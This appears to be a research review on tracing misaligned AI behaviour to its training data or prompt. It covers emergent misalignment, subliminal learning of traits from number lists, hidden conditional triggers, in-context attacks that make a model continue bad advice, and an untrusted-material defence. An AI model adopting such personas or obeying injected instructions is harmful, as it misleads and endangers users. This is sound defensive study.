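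It did very well on real conversations, though. Training on all the English conversations in OpenAssistant, a public dataset written by volunteers, raised a model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the safest 5 percent, as ranked by the method that needs the least compute, gave the same instruction-following score but an evil score of 0.8. The differences in evil score are small on a scale of 100, but a developer who can do without 95 percent of a dataset has far less to inspect.

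Asking a language model to read each example can work even better. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a July 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove, retraining after each removal.

| Method for choosing 6,000 examples to remove | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
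|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in internal activity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe (similar to a persona vector) | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model that reads each example | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The influence function, the most elaborate method, barely beat choosing examples at random. It removed more of the bad examples than the method based on changes in internal activity but left twice as much misalignment, so some bad examples evidently cause more misalignment than others.

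Reading the examples works here because reckless financial advice is recognizable, but some examples that weaken a model's safety training look harmless. Reddy and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which 100 harmless-looking examples, chosen by their gradients, raised the success rate of attacks on a model to over 70 percent, while 100 random examples raised it to 13 percent. In their own experiment, they removed a fifth of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, trained models on the rest, and attacked them with automatically generated strings of text. For one Qwen model, the attacks worked 47.7 percent of the time after training on the full dataset, 47.3 percent when a language model chose what to remove, and 37 percent when gradients guided the choice.

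### When every example is bad

Paulo and colleagues studied a harder case, training OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, with no good examples mixed in, and asking whether some contributed more than others to the model's misalignment.

Training on the full dataset produced misaligned answers about 45 percent of the time, and removing a random fifth of the data made hardly any difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40 percent, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. Removing the examples rated most harmful by WildGuard, a model that scores how harmful a text is, had no significant effect.

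The least influential examples seem to hold misalignment down, since it rises when they are removed from the training data. But a model trained only on those examples still becomes misaligned. The same example can therefore raise or lower the rate of misalignment, depending on what else is in the dataset, and a single score per example can't capture that. The paper acknowledges that its method can't detect interactions between examples.

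It also took few examples to misalign the model. Training on a random 5 percent, or about 295, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all 5,900. A single pass over 59 examples wasn't enough. But when the researchers repeated the examples until the model had received as many updates as in the full run, the 59 most influential reproduced most of the misalignment, while the 59 least influential barely caused any.

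Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain why some examples had a so much stronger effect than others. They had another model rate each example for wrongness, overconfidence, subtlety, potential for harm and the vulnerability of the person asking. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but choosing examples by these ratings changed the results less than choosing them by influence. Part of the explanation may be how well the model learns the narrow task. A model trained on the least influential fifth of the examples gave bad career advice just under 80 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent for a model trained on the full dataset. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that misalignment mostly rose as a model got better at predicting its narrow training data.

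Without an explanation, an auditor can't make a general list of what to look for. A list made with one model is also less useful for another. Paulo and colleagues found that filtering OLMo's data with scores computed from other models usually had a weaker effect. For the career and education datasets, two models' scores were sometimes negatively correlated.

Methods can also disagree about the same model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Agreement was low between methods based on gradients, internal activity, general-purpose text embeddings and shared words. An auditor who has used only one method to identify the examples responsible should therefore retrain the model without them before drawing conclusions.

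### A bad habit nobody planted

All these misaligned models learned from data that researchers had made bad on purpose. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) investigates a fault that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B. The model refused harmful requests until its developers trained it on 378,000 pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair marked. After that, it often complied when a harmful request included an instruction about the answer's form. It might refuse to write a false message about a competitor but agree if the message had to be under 50 words.

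The Goodfire researchers collected 150 such requests and averaged the difference in internal activity between the new model's answers and the old model's refusals. They then looked for training pairs in which the preferred answer differed from the rejected one in the same direction. Many of the top-ranked pairs had their labels reversed, so that the preferred answer went along with an explicit or insulting request and the rejected one declined.

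Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behavior by 63 percent. Swapping the labels on pairs near the top of the ranking reduced it by 78 percent, with a small loss in math performance. The method cost about $30 for the whole dataset, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model that read the examples. The two more expensive methods worked better when the researchers removed only a few pairs, but worse when they removed many.

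Twenty language models had written the answers, and the dataset recorded which model wrote each one. Dropping the answers from the four worst models reduced the behavior by 84 percent, more than any other method did. This probably discarded more data than the other methods, but it is easy for a developer to do if someone recorded the sources.

### When removal does no better than chance

Rosser and Lee used the financial advice test to check their methods, then studied ordinary habits. They fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviors that emerged, including putting words in bold, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling people that their feelings are valid and refusing harmful requests. They then removed the 10 or 25 percent of examples that each method ranked as most responsible, and retrained the model.

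Removing the examples supposedly responsible for refusal made it less common, but for most of the other behaviors, this worked no better than removing random examples. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10 percent of the dataset didn't make the model say it any less.

Two further experiments suggest why. When Rosser and Lee trained only on coding problems, the model still leaned liberal and presented both sides, but it didn't learn to refuse. When they deleted every bold marker from the training data, the model used bold just as often. Their best guess is that earlier training had already given the model a general assistant character with most of these habits, and that almost any assistant examples will bring it out. Refusal is different because the model learned it from the fine-tuning examples.

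Removing examples worked somewhat better on a version of OLMo 3 from before that earlier assistant-style training, especially for comments about feelings. This gives the explanation some support. But the project was short, and the model gave a usable answer only about half the time. Rosser and Lee say the explanation needs more testing.

Another possibility is that the scores identify the right examples but deleting them is the wrong intervention. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how often models decline to answer questions that have no known answer. They used influence functions to pick 2.5 percent of the fine-tuning examples for each of four models. Deleting these examples or counting them double had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but rewriting the answers had large effects, whether the new answers declined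 to respond or responded confidently. Rewriting a random 2.5 percent of the examples had smaller effects.

A comparison with averages may explain this. Deleting a number close to the mean hardly changes the mean, however many numbers there are. Replacing one of *n* numbers, *x*, with a very different number *y* changes the mean by (*y* − *x*)/*n*, which can be large even if *x* was close to the mean. Similarly, if one of many similar answers is deleted, the model still learns the same thing from the rest, but rewriting that answer gives the model a contrary example to learn from.

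Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. On the HarmBench safety test, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.84 after normal fine-tuning and 0.83 after they deleted the most influential examples. Rewriting those examples to comply with the requests lowered the score to 0.42, compared with 0.63 for rewriting random examples. On another safety test, however, random rewriting did almost as much damage as targeted rewriting, so part of the effect comes from changing 2.5 percent of the answers, whichever ones they are. A small part of the dataset can therefore matter even if deleting it has little effect, because someone who tampered with it could still change the model a great deal.

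### Villains on the web

If fine-tuning brings out a malicious character that was already there, the character must come from pretraining. Vetter and colleagues looked for the documents it came from. They compared the internal features of models trained on good and bad advice, and found 25 that could make a well-behaved model misaligned when artificially turned up. They then searched a million web pages for the text that most strongly activated 23 of these features.

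Many of the top pages described fictional villains or people controlling and dominating others. Others shared only a mocking or cynical tone. For some features, no single topic made up more than a tenth of the top results. A filter for harmful subjects would miss much of this material, and sarcasm is too common online to filter out without losing much of the internet's text.

Vetter and colleagues didn't have the models' pretraining data, so they searched a public corpus that probably resembles it. They also didn't show that the pages they found created the features. A cookbook might strongly activate a model's recipe feature even if the model was never trained on that book.

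The researchers could, however, test whether fine-tuning on such pages causes misalignment, and mostly it doesn't. Training on 1,000 of the pages, tidied up and presented as answers to questions, produced at most 4.6 percent misaligned answers, and when the rate was that high, about a third of the model's output was incoherent. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same pages raised the rate to 10.4 percent, with far less incoherence. New questions and answers based on random pages gave about 4 percent under the same training settings.

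The subject matter of the examples therefore contributes, but so does their form. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that changing only the format of the training prompts greatly altered how much misalignment they caused. Vetter and colleagues offer one possible interpretation, that the model learned about villains in pretraining and the synthetic examples only teach it that the assistant is one. This would explain why a few examples can be enough.

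### Scarce, plentiful or interchangeable

The experiments don't suggest that attribution fails because there is too much data. Reddy and colleagues scored almost a million examples in an hour, and Goodfire traced a real fault through 378,000 pairs. The most discouraging results came from Rosser and Lee, who used only 25,000 examples.

Influence functions get worse when each example is a large part of the dataset, but retraining then takes little enough compute to replace them, so scarcity of data isn't the main problem either.

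Attribution mostly fails when a behavior comes from many interchangeable examples. Suppose, as with filters, that a dataset holds *N* examples that encourage a behavior and the model needs only *k* of them to learn it. Deleting some has little effect until fewer than *k* remain. For the bad career advice, *N* was 5,900 and a random 295 were enough, so an auditor might have to remove over 95 percent of the examples before the model improved. Where fine-tuning only brings out a character the model learned in pretraining, *N* may be nearly the whole dataset. It may then be impossible for any method to identify the responsible examples.

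This also explains the successes. Refusal depends on particular examples, so Rosser and Lee could reduce it and Goodfire could trace its loss. In the mixed datasets, the good half didn't encourage the bad behavior, so removing the bad half was enough.

A more sample-efficient model has a smaller *k*. In a large dataset full of similar examples, this makes attribution harder, because more of them could each have caused the behavior. If a user fine-tunes a model on only twenty examples and it misbehaves, there are few possible causes, and a day of retraining will probably identify the right one. For the large dataset, removing whole sources or subjects at a time is more likely to work than removing the top-scoring examples, because it removes many interchangeable examples together. Goodfire could do this with OLMo 2 because its developers had recorded which model wrote each answer.

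## Harmless-looking data that carries a trait

If a model misbehaves after training on a small dataset, someone can read the dataset. This worked for Rosser and Lee, whose language model picked out nearly all of 6,000 pieces of reckless financial advice, but the recklessness was visible in the text. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that shows no sign of it.

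### From numbers to wolves

The experiment uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) largely followed the original procedure with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model.

1. They gave the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. It told the teacher that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time.
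2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They threw out any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000.
4. They fine-tuned the student on those answers without showing it the teacher's system prompt.
5. They asked the student about its favorite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Before training, 8.9 percent of the student's answers mentioned wolves. After the student was trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, the figure rose as high as 50.4 percent with Qwen's default system prompt and 97.9 percent with a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT.

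Cloud and colleagues had first done this with a preference for owls in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They found that code and written-out reasoning could carry traits too, and that a misaligned teacher could make its student misaligned. But the owl preference didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Ten thousand lists is a lot of data for learning one preference, but one person could read them all in about 28 hours, at ten seconds a list. That person would find no sign of the preference for wolves.

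### Why the starting model matters

A hypothetical model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how training on numbers can pass on a preference for an animal. Both weights start at 0. The model's fondness for owls equals *a*, and the number it writes equals *a* + *b*. A developer raises *a* to 1 in one copy, the teacher, which makes it fond of owls and changes the number it writes from 0 to 1. A second copy, the student, starts from the original weights and is trained to write 1. Both weights affect the number equally, so training raises each to 0.5, giving the student half the teacher's fondness for owls.

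In a different model, the number might equal *b* − *a*. Training that model to write 1 would raise *b* to 0.5 and lower *a* to −0.5, making it less fond of owls.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose the teacher's weights have moved a small distance Δ from the shared starting point, and *J* is a table of how much each weight affects each output on the number task. The teacher's outputs have then changed by about *J*Δ. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference from those outputs, its first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. Multiplying that step by Δ shows whether it goes the teacher's way:

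Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

A square can't be negative, so the first step never moves the student in the opposite direction from the teacher's change. If that change affects the numbers at all, the step moves the student partly in the same direction.

The proof covers only one small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps needn't stay aligned with the teacher's change, especially if the teacher has moved far from the starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that the alignment lasted in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits.

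Something similar seems to happen inside language models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the teacher's system prompt mostly acts like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activity. Training on the numbers gives the student a closely matching vector. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed over half of the acquired preference. They could also predict which preferences would fail to transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither adding the vector directly to the original model nor training on the numbers affected the model's favorite animal.

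### Small leanings that add up

A more general explanation, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, doesn't require a teacher to write the data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with a score for each training example. For a prompt *p*, a response *r* and a system prompt *s* that describes some behavior, the score is

log Pr(*r* | *s*, *p*) − log Pr(*r* | *p*)

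A response's score is positive if the system prompt makes the response more likely. Suppose that "You really love owls" makes each of 10,000 number lists 2 percent more likely. Each list then scores about 0.0198, and the total is about 198. If each score were randomly positive or negative, the scores would mostly cancel out, typically leaving a total of about 2 or −2. The figures are invented, but they show how a dataset can lean strongly toward a behavior even when no single example does so noticeably.

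Adding up scores makes sense only if the examples push the model in comparable directions. Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that a model's log probabilities have a simple structure:

log Pr(*r* | *s*, *p*) ≈ *ψ*(*p*, *r*) · *φ*(*s*)

Here *ψ* turns each prompt and response into a vector of roughly 10,000 numbers, and *φ* does the same for each system prompt. Earlier measurements on real models support this approximation. Fine-tuning then moves the model in roughly the direction of the sum of its examples' vectors. If that sum points the same way as the owl prompt's vector, the model behaves somewhat as if it had been given that prompt.

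To test the idea, the researchers took an ordinary dataset of paired answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. They scored each pair by how much a system prompt, such as an instruction to respond in Spanish, increased a model's preference for the better answer. Then they trained another model on only the highest-scoring pairs. That model answered in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. The same method produced animal preferences and an "evil ruler" persona, and it worked across model families.

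In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of MIT lecture notes on this work, Syla and Li (2026) conclude that inspecting examples one at a time can be misleading. They also describe the training as elicitation, because the model could presumably already speak Spanish.

### Why it takes thousands of examples

A few examples wouldn't be enough to pass on a trait in the number experiments. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked whether a small dataset lacks the necessary information or is just too noisy. They gave the teacher a known steering vector and trained only a vector in the student, so they could measure how closely the two matched.

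The student fell well short of matching the teacher when trained on the numbers the teacher wrote, even with tens of thousands of lists. It matched almost perfectly with only a few hundred lists when trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token. A small dataset is therefore enough to identify the trait, and most of the extra data serves to average out random variation in the numbers the teacher wrote.

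It's like testing a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time. In 10,000 flips, it should land heads about 100 more times than a fair coin would, which is only twice the typical random variation. If the probability were printed on the coin, you could learn it by looking once.

Developers often train one model on another's probabilities, because this teaches the student more per token. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that in this kind of training, a few hundred distinct texts produced about 90 percent as much transfer as 20,000 did.

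Better learning methods can't remove the randomness from text that a teacher has already written, so they probably won't let a student pick up a trait from ten lists of numbers instead of 10,000. But current methods don't extract everything the text carries. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) recovered the teacher's preference from some datasets that had no effect on the student. When they changed how the student trained, some of the models that had shown no effect picked up the preference. A dataset that is harmless with today's training methods may not stay harmless as those methods improve.

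### When the trait gets through

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead.

*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, reports that the effect returns at every size if researchers adjust the training speed and use enough data. When they trained all the weights, the effect took up to a million examples to appear. Repeating lists helped less than adding new ones. Training on 10,000 lists 40 times had less effect than training on 25,800 lists twice.

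The effect also depends on the prompt. The Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 percent without it. An auditor who tested it without the system prompt could easily miss the change.

A shared starting model helps a trait transfer much more easily but isn't strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small student models, paired with various teachers, and examined those that developed a stronger preference than any control. Among these, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when the teacher and student were the same Pythia model. When the two had different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, the median was 0.8 points, though the largest increase was 61.1. *Subliminal learning across models* reports that traits also transferred between model families through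 ordinary prose, even after a language model told what to look for had filtered the text.

Harmless-looking data can also carry more serious traits than a love of wolves. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained Llama teachers to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The teachers then answered ordinary questions on many subjects, and Gemini 2.5 Flash removed any answers that looked misaligned. Students were trained on the remaining answers, 1,200 per pass, which a person could read in a few days. These students were misaligned 57.6 percent of the time, compared with 6.7 percent for the original model.

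The subject of the data still mattered. Solutions to math problems, 7,500 per pass, raised the rate to only 25.6 percent. The work also appears under the title *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, which attributes misalignment to interactions between the fine-tuning data, the pretraining data and the training method, rather than to isolated harmful examples.

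### Fitting a prompt to the data

Software can sometimes find a trait in the data that a reader can't. Hu and colleagues look for the system prompt that would make the original model most likely to produce the dataset. Their method, SALVE, first adjusts a block of numbers that stands in for the system prompt, then has the model put that block into words. It keeps the wordings that best predict the data.

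SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts when given lists of numbers from teacher models that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls. GPT-5.4-mini, which saw examples from the data and proposed prompts to explain them, never named the right animal. One of its suggestions for the cat data described a strict solver of number puzzles, which reasonably fits how the data look.

SALVE also worked on the kind of selected data that Aden-Ali and colleagues used, but was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector. SALVE needs a model that can interpret the hidden pattern, so the auditor has to know or guess which model to use. A provenance record would help the auditor choose.

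### What the record has to include

A record of which model wrote the data could help an auditor find a risk that they would miss by reading the data. If the record identified the misaligned Llama teachers, the auditor could question them and would find that they gave misaligned answers about 83 percent of the time. The developer could also reduce the risk, though not remove it, by choosing a teacher from another model family.

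A record of where the data came from needs more than the model's name. In the wolf experiment, the teacher was the same Qwen model as the student, with one extra instruction, so a record listing only "Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct" would be accurate but omit the cause. It would also need to include the system prompt, any fine-tuning, and probably the teacher's own teachers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracks an owl preference through a chain of ten models, each trained on numbers from the one before, and describes its decay as slow.

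A trait may come from a model other than the one that wrote the text. Askin and colleagues had one misaligned teacher supply the probabilities while a different one wrote the text. When a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring supplied the probabilities, students were misaligned about 52 percent of the time, whichever teacher had written the text. When the probabilities came from a teacher misaligned on sports summaries, the rate was 13 to 16 percent. Students also became misaligned when they wrote all the text themselves and the teacher only scored it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that traits can pass through a judge model's scores in reinforcement learning, but only for some combinations of models and traits.

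The record therefore has to name every model that wrote, scored or selected the data. Selection is easy to overlook, but in the Spanish experiment the original writers had done nothing unusual, and the trait came entirely from which pairs someone chose to keep.

Even with a complete record, testing the teacher may not reveal what the student will learn. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student can pick up a related preference, such as a liking for a different color, more strongly than the teacher's own. Some traits also appear only under certain conditions. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on number sequences the teacher generated. The student answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and for none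 of the others. An auditor who tested both models without using a female name would miss the behavior.

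## Behavior that comes from examples in the prompt

The misaligned and wolf-loving models changed because someone trained them, so there was always a dataset to read, rank or trace. A prompt can change what a model does without any training.

A model processes the whole prompt without changing its weights. Attention heads, small components in every layer, pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, so an example near the top of the prompt can affect the model's internal activity as it produces the answer. That effect doesn't carry over to the next conversation, and Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, describes this kind of learning as "discarded after every instance".

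Training-data tools have no record of such an example, because it was never in a training set.

### Examples as evidence

Researchers explain in-context learning in several ways, which may describe the same process at different levels. Some attribute it to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and copy what came next. Others find that a model condenses the examples into a vector that represents the task. Still others argue that the model's layers imitate a few steps of training.

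Another account treats the examples as evidence. According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model has some initial degree of belief in various concepts, such as the character it should play, and each example updates it by Bayes' rule:

log odds of a character after the examples = log odds before + sum of log [Pr(example | character) / Pr(example | ordinary assistant)]

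Suppose the odds of some character start at 1 to 1,000,000, and each example is ten times as likely to come from that character as from the ordinary assistant. After five examples the odds are 1 to 10, after six they are even, and after seven they are 10 to 1. The sixth and seventh examples therefore raise the probability from 9 percent to 91 percent. If each example were 100 times as likely to come from the character, three would be enough to make the odds even.

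Berczi, Kim and colleagues found a similar jump in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B short questions and answers containing harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as where he was born. With about six of these in the prompt, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. With about ten, its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from 92 to 53 out of 100. The drop was smaller on a wider set of 38 questions, from 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 adopted the identity almost as readily, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.

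This behavior still depends mostly on pretraining. The prompt never mentions Hitler's opinions, so the model must have learned them earlier, along with which facts point to him. Other datasets from earlier fine-tuning experiments, including lists of German cities and Israeli dishes, had essentially no effect even with 90 examples in the prompt. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the model can only switch to a coherent character that is well represented in its pretraining data. Tracing the behavior to that data might therefore explain how the model could imitate Hitler, but not why it did so in this conversation.

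They also made the switch conditional by putting special tags on the facts about Hitler and including an equal number of ordinary assistant answers without tags. The model then adopted the character mainly when the question had the tags too.

### Eight pieces of bad advice

Emergent misalignment can also come from examples in a prompt. Betley and colleagues, who discovered it in fine-tuned models, tried and failed to produce it this way. Afonin and colleagues succeeded in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, first released in October 2025. They explain it as a conflict between a model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context, and found that telling models to prioritize the context made the misalignment worse.

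An independent test followed in August 2026, in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a prompt containing eight examples of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 other questions. They repeated this with ten different sets of examples. The model gave misaligned answers 30.6 percent of the time after the financial advice and 32.3 percent after the sports advice. When asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, for example, it recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home. The rates hardly changed when the researchers left out every question related to money, physical risk, health or crime.

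When the same advice appeared as excerpts from documents, under 1 percent of the answers were misaligned. The researchers then varied the presentation of one set of financial advice:

| How the prompt presented the advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as bad examples | 0% |
| A log of an assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| Ordinary example questions and answers | 37.5% |
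| The log, with an instruction to continue in the same style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

The instruction had no effect when the documents contained sensible advice. The model had to see bad advice and also treat it as a pattern to continue. This is reassuring about ordinary web searches, where models normally receive the results as information to consult. It also suggests defending models by telling them not to trust the material. When a user's message told Gemini to continue the bad pattern, between 40 and 56 percent of its answers were misaligned. Adding a system message that marked the material as untrusted evidence reduced this to none out of 105 in each of four tests. Those attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew about the defense might do better.

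### More examples and bigger models

With two, four or eight pieces of financial advice in the prompt, about 40 percent of Gemini's answers were misaligned. The rate fell to 27 percent with 16 pieces and stayed below 15 percent with 32 or more, partly because the model refused more often. With false beliefs, a less harmful kind of example, the rate was 3 percent for two examples and between 14 and 17 percent for four to 32. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so the decline with financial advice may come from the particular examples added or the length of the prompt.

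Other models were less susceptible. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9 percent of the time after bad financial advice and 12.5 percent after false beliefs. Kimi K2.5 did so 1.6 and 6.2 percent of the time. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, but Liu and colleagues collected only about 32 answers per model in each condition, so the true rates could still be several percent.

The evidence on model size is weak. Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion weights all gave misaligned answers less than 3 percent of the time, too rarely to show whether the effect changes with size, and there was no consistent difference between examples and documents. Giving open-weight models up to 128 examples mostly made them refuse or write incoherently. The developer's training seems to matter more than size, though an experiment that varied only one of them would be better evidence.

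### Taking passages out of the prompt

Finding which part of a prompt caused a behavior is much easier than finding which part of a training corpus did, because anyone who can run the model can delete a passage and see whether the behavior changes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a standard procedure.

1. Split the context into passages, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random selection, giving each passage an even chance of staying.
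3. Run the model on what is left and record the probability *p* that it gives to the original answer. It doesn't write a new one.
4. Convert *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), called the logit, which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear formula better.
5. Repeat, then fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which passages were present. Each passage's weight is its score.

The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many of them to zero. This works because most answers depend on only a few passages. It also keeps the number of deletions small. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

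Suppose a bank's assistant answers "No" when asked whether Ms. Lee must pay a transfer fee, and its prompt contains four passages. A is a fee table that lists transfers as free, B is a newsletter that mentions free transfers, C gives the opening hours and D the address. The procedure might find

logit = −4 + 3A + 2B + 0C + 0D

where each letter is 1 if the passage is present and 0 if it isn't. With everything present, the logit is 1 and the probability of "No" is 73 percent. Without the newsletter it is 27 percent, without the fee table 12 percent, and without either 2 percent. Deleting the opening hours or the address changes nothing.

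Now suppose A says gold-card holders pay no fee and B says Ms. Lee has a gold card. Neither passage helps without the other. Say the logit is 3 when both are present and −3 otherwise. The best linear fit over all 16 combinations (ignoring LASSO's penalty) is −4.5 + 3A + 3B. It correctly picks out A and B, but it can't show that they work only together.

If each passage said that Ms. Lee pays no fee, either would be enough by itself, and the best fit would be −1.5 + 3A + 3B. The scores are the same, although the passages work in opposite ways.

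| Passages left in | Both needed: true probability | Both needed: linear estimate | Either enough: true probability | Either enough: linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 95% | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| Only one of them | 5% | 18% | 95% | 82% |
| Neither | 5% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

Someone who wanted to correct the answer could delete either passage when both are needed, but would have to delete both when either is enough. Adding a term for the pair, A × B, distinguishes the two cases, because its weight is +6 in the first and −6 in the second.

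The number of pairs grows quickly, from six for four passages to 4,753 for 98 sentences, and larger groups can matter too. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for the few important groups instead of testing them all, but this still takes about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 passages. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found that when a large group of passages matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. Using this pattern, they needed about a tenth as many runs. Their method predicted the effects of deletions about 15 to 25 percent better than scoring each passage separately, and the separate scoring stopped improving however many runs they added.

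The bad financial advice would be a hard case for random deletion. If two examples are as effective as eight, giving each of the eight a 50 percent chance of being deleted will usually change very little, since at least two remain about 96 percent of the time. All eight could therefore score close to zero. This is the problem of interchangeable examples again, but it is much easier to deal with in a prompt, because an auditor can delete all eight together and run the model once.

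### Why this works better than searching a corpus

Deleting part of a prompt and rerunning the model shows exactly how the removal changes the output, without retraining or an approximation like the influence function. ContextCite uses 32 runs, each taking about as long as the model needs to process the prompt and answer once, while leave-one-out retraining took thousands of training runs even for a tiny model.

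Researchers can therefore check the scores against new deletions on thousands of prompts. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) did this for three models on three main datasets. ContextCite's predictions had a rank correlation between 0.77 and 0.97 with the real effects, where 1 means identical order. In the original experiments, Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid malicious instructions in the context. When these instructions changed the answer, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential passage more than 95 percent of the time.

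Later methods need even less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of deleting one passage at a time, partly by using a smaller model to rule out unimportant passages. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use deletions once to learn which attention heads are informative, then score new prompts from the attention weights without deleting anything. Their method was about as accurate as repeated deletion, and it can also trace an answer back to the reasoning the model wrote before it.

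Long conversations are harder to trace because a model often restates information several times before using it. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline assistant that promises a full refund from travel insurance. A single round of attribution leads to a message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. The paper's method repeats the search from each earlier message it finds until it reaches what the customer or a tool originally supplied. In the paper's tests, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38 percent to 82–94 percent. Language models wrote the reference answers for these tests, and people checked only a small share.

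### What the model already knew

Behavior can be hard to attribute to an example in the prompt because pretraining may also have contributed to it. If the model learned a fact in pretraining, deleting the passage that states it from the prompt may not change the answer. A low attribution score can therefore mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the weights contain the same information.

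Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned models on one collection of cybersecurity documents, then gave them questions along with three passages from that collection and three from another. None of the four attribution methods reliably identified the passages the model had been trained on. The best was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The test's design may partly explain this result, since the models could have been trained on some passages from the second collection during pretraining.

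A low score still correctly indicates that deleting the passage wouldn't change the answer, but that isn't enough for an auditor who wants to find out where the model got a dangerous fact. The auditor can run the model without the passage to see whether it still produces the fact. If it does, the auditor still has to search the corpus for the source.

### What a log has to contain

None of this works unless someone kept the prompt. A user usually can't supply it, because the model may also have received a company's hidden instructions, retrieved documents and output from other software. Keeping only the last message may not be enough. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) examines how a model's stated beliefs and actions shift over a long context, including when it is reading or doing research and nobody is trying to persuade it.

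The log also has to preserve the order and labels of the messages. When Grok was told to continue the pattern, it gave misaligned answers 35.2 percent of the time if the bad financial advice appeared as its own earlier replies, and 1 percent of the time if the same text appeared as a tool's output. These two cases would look the same in a transcript without labels.

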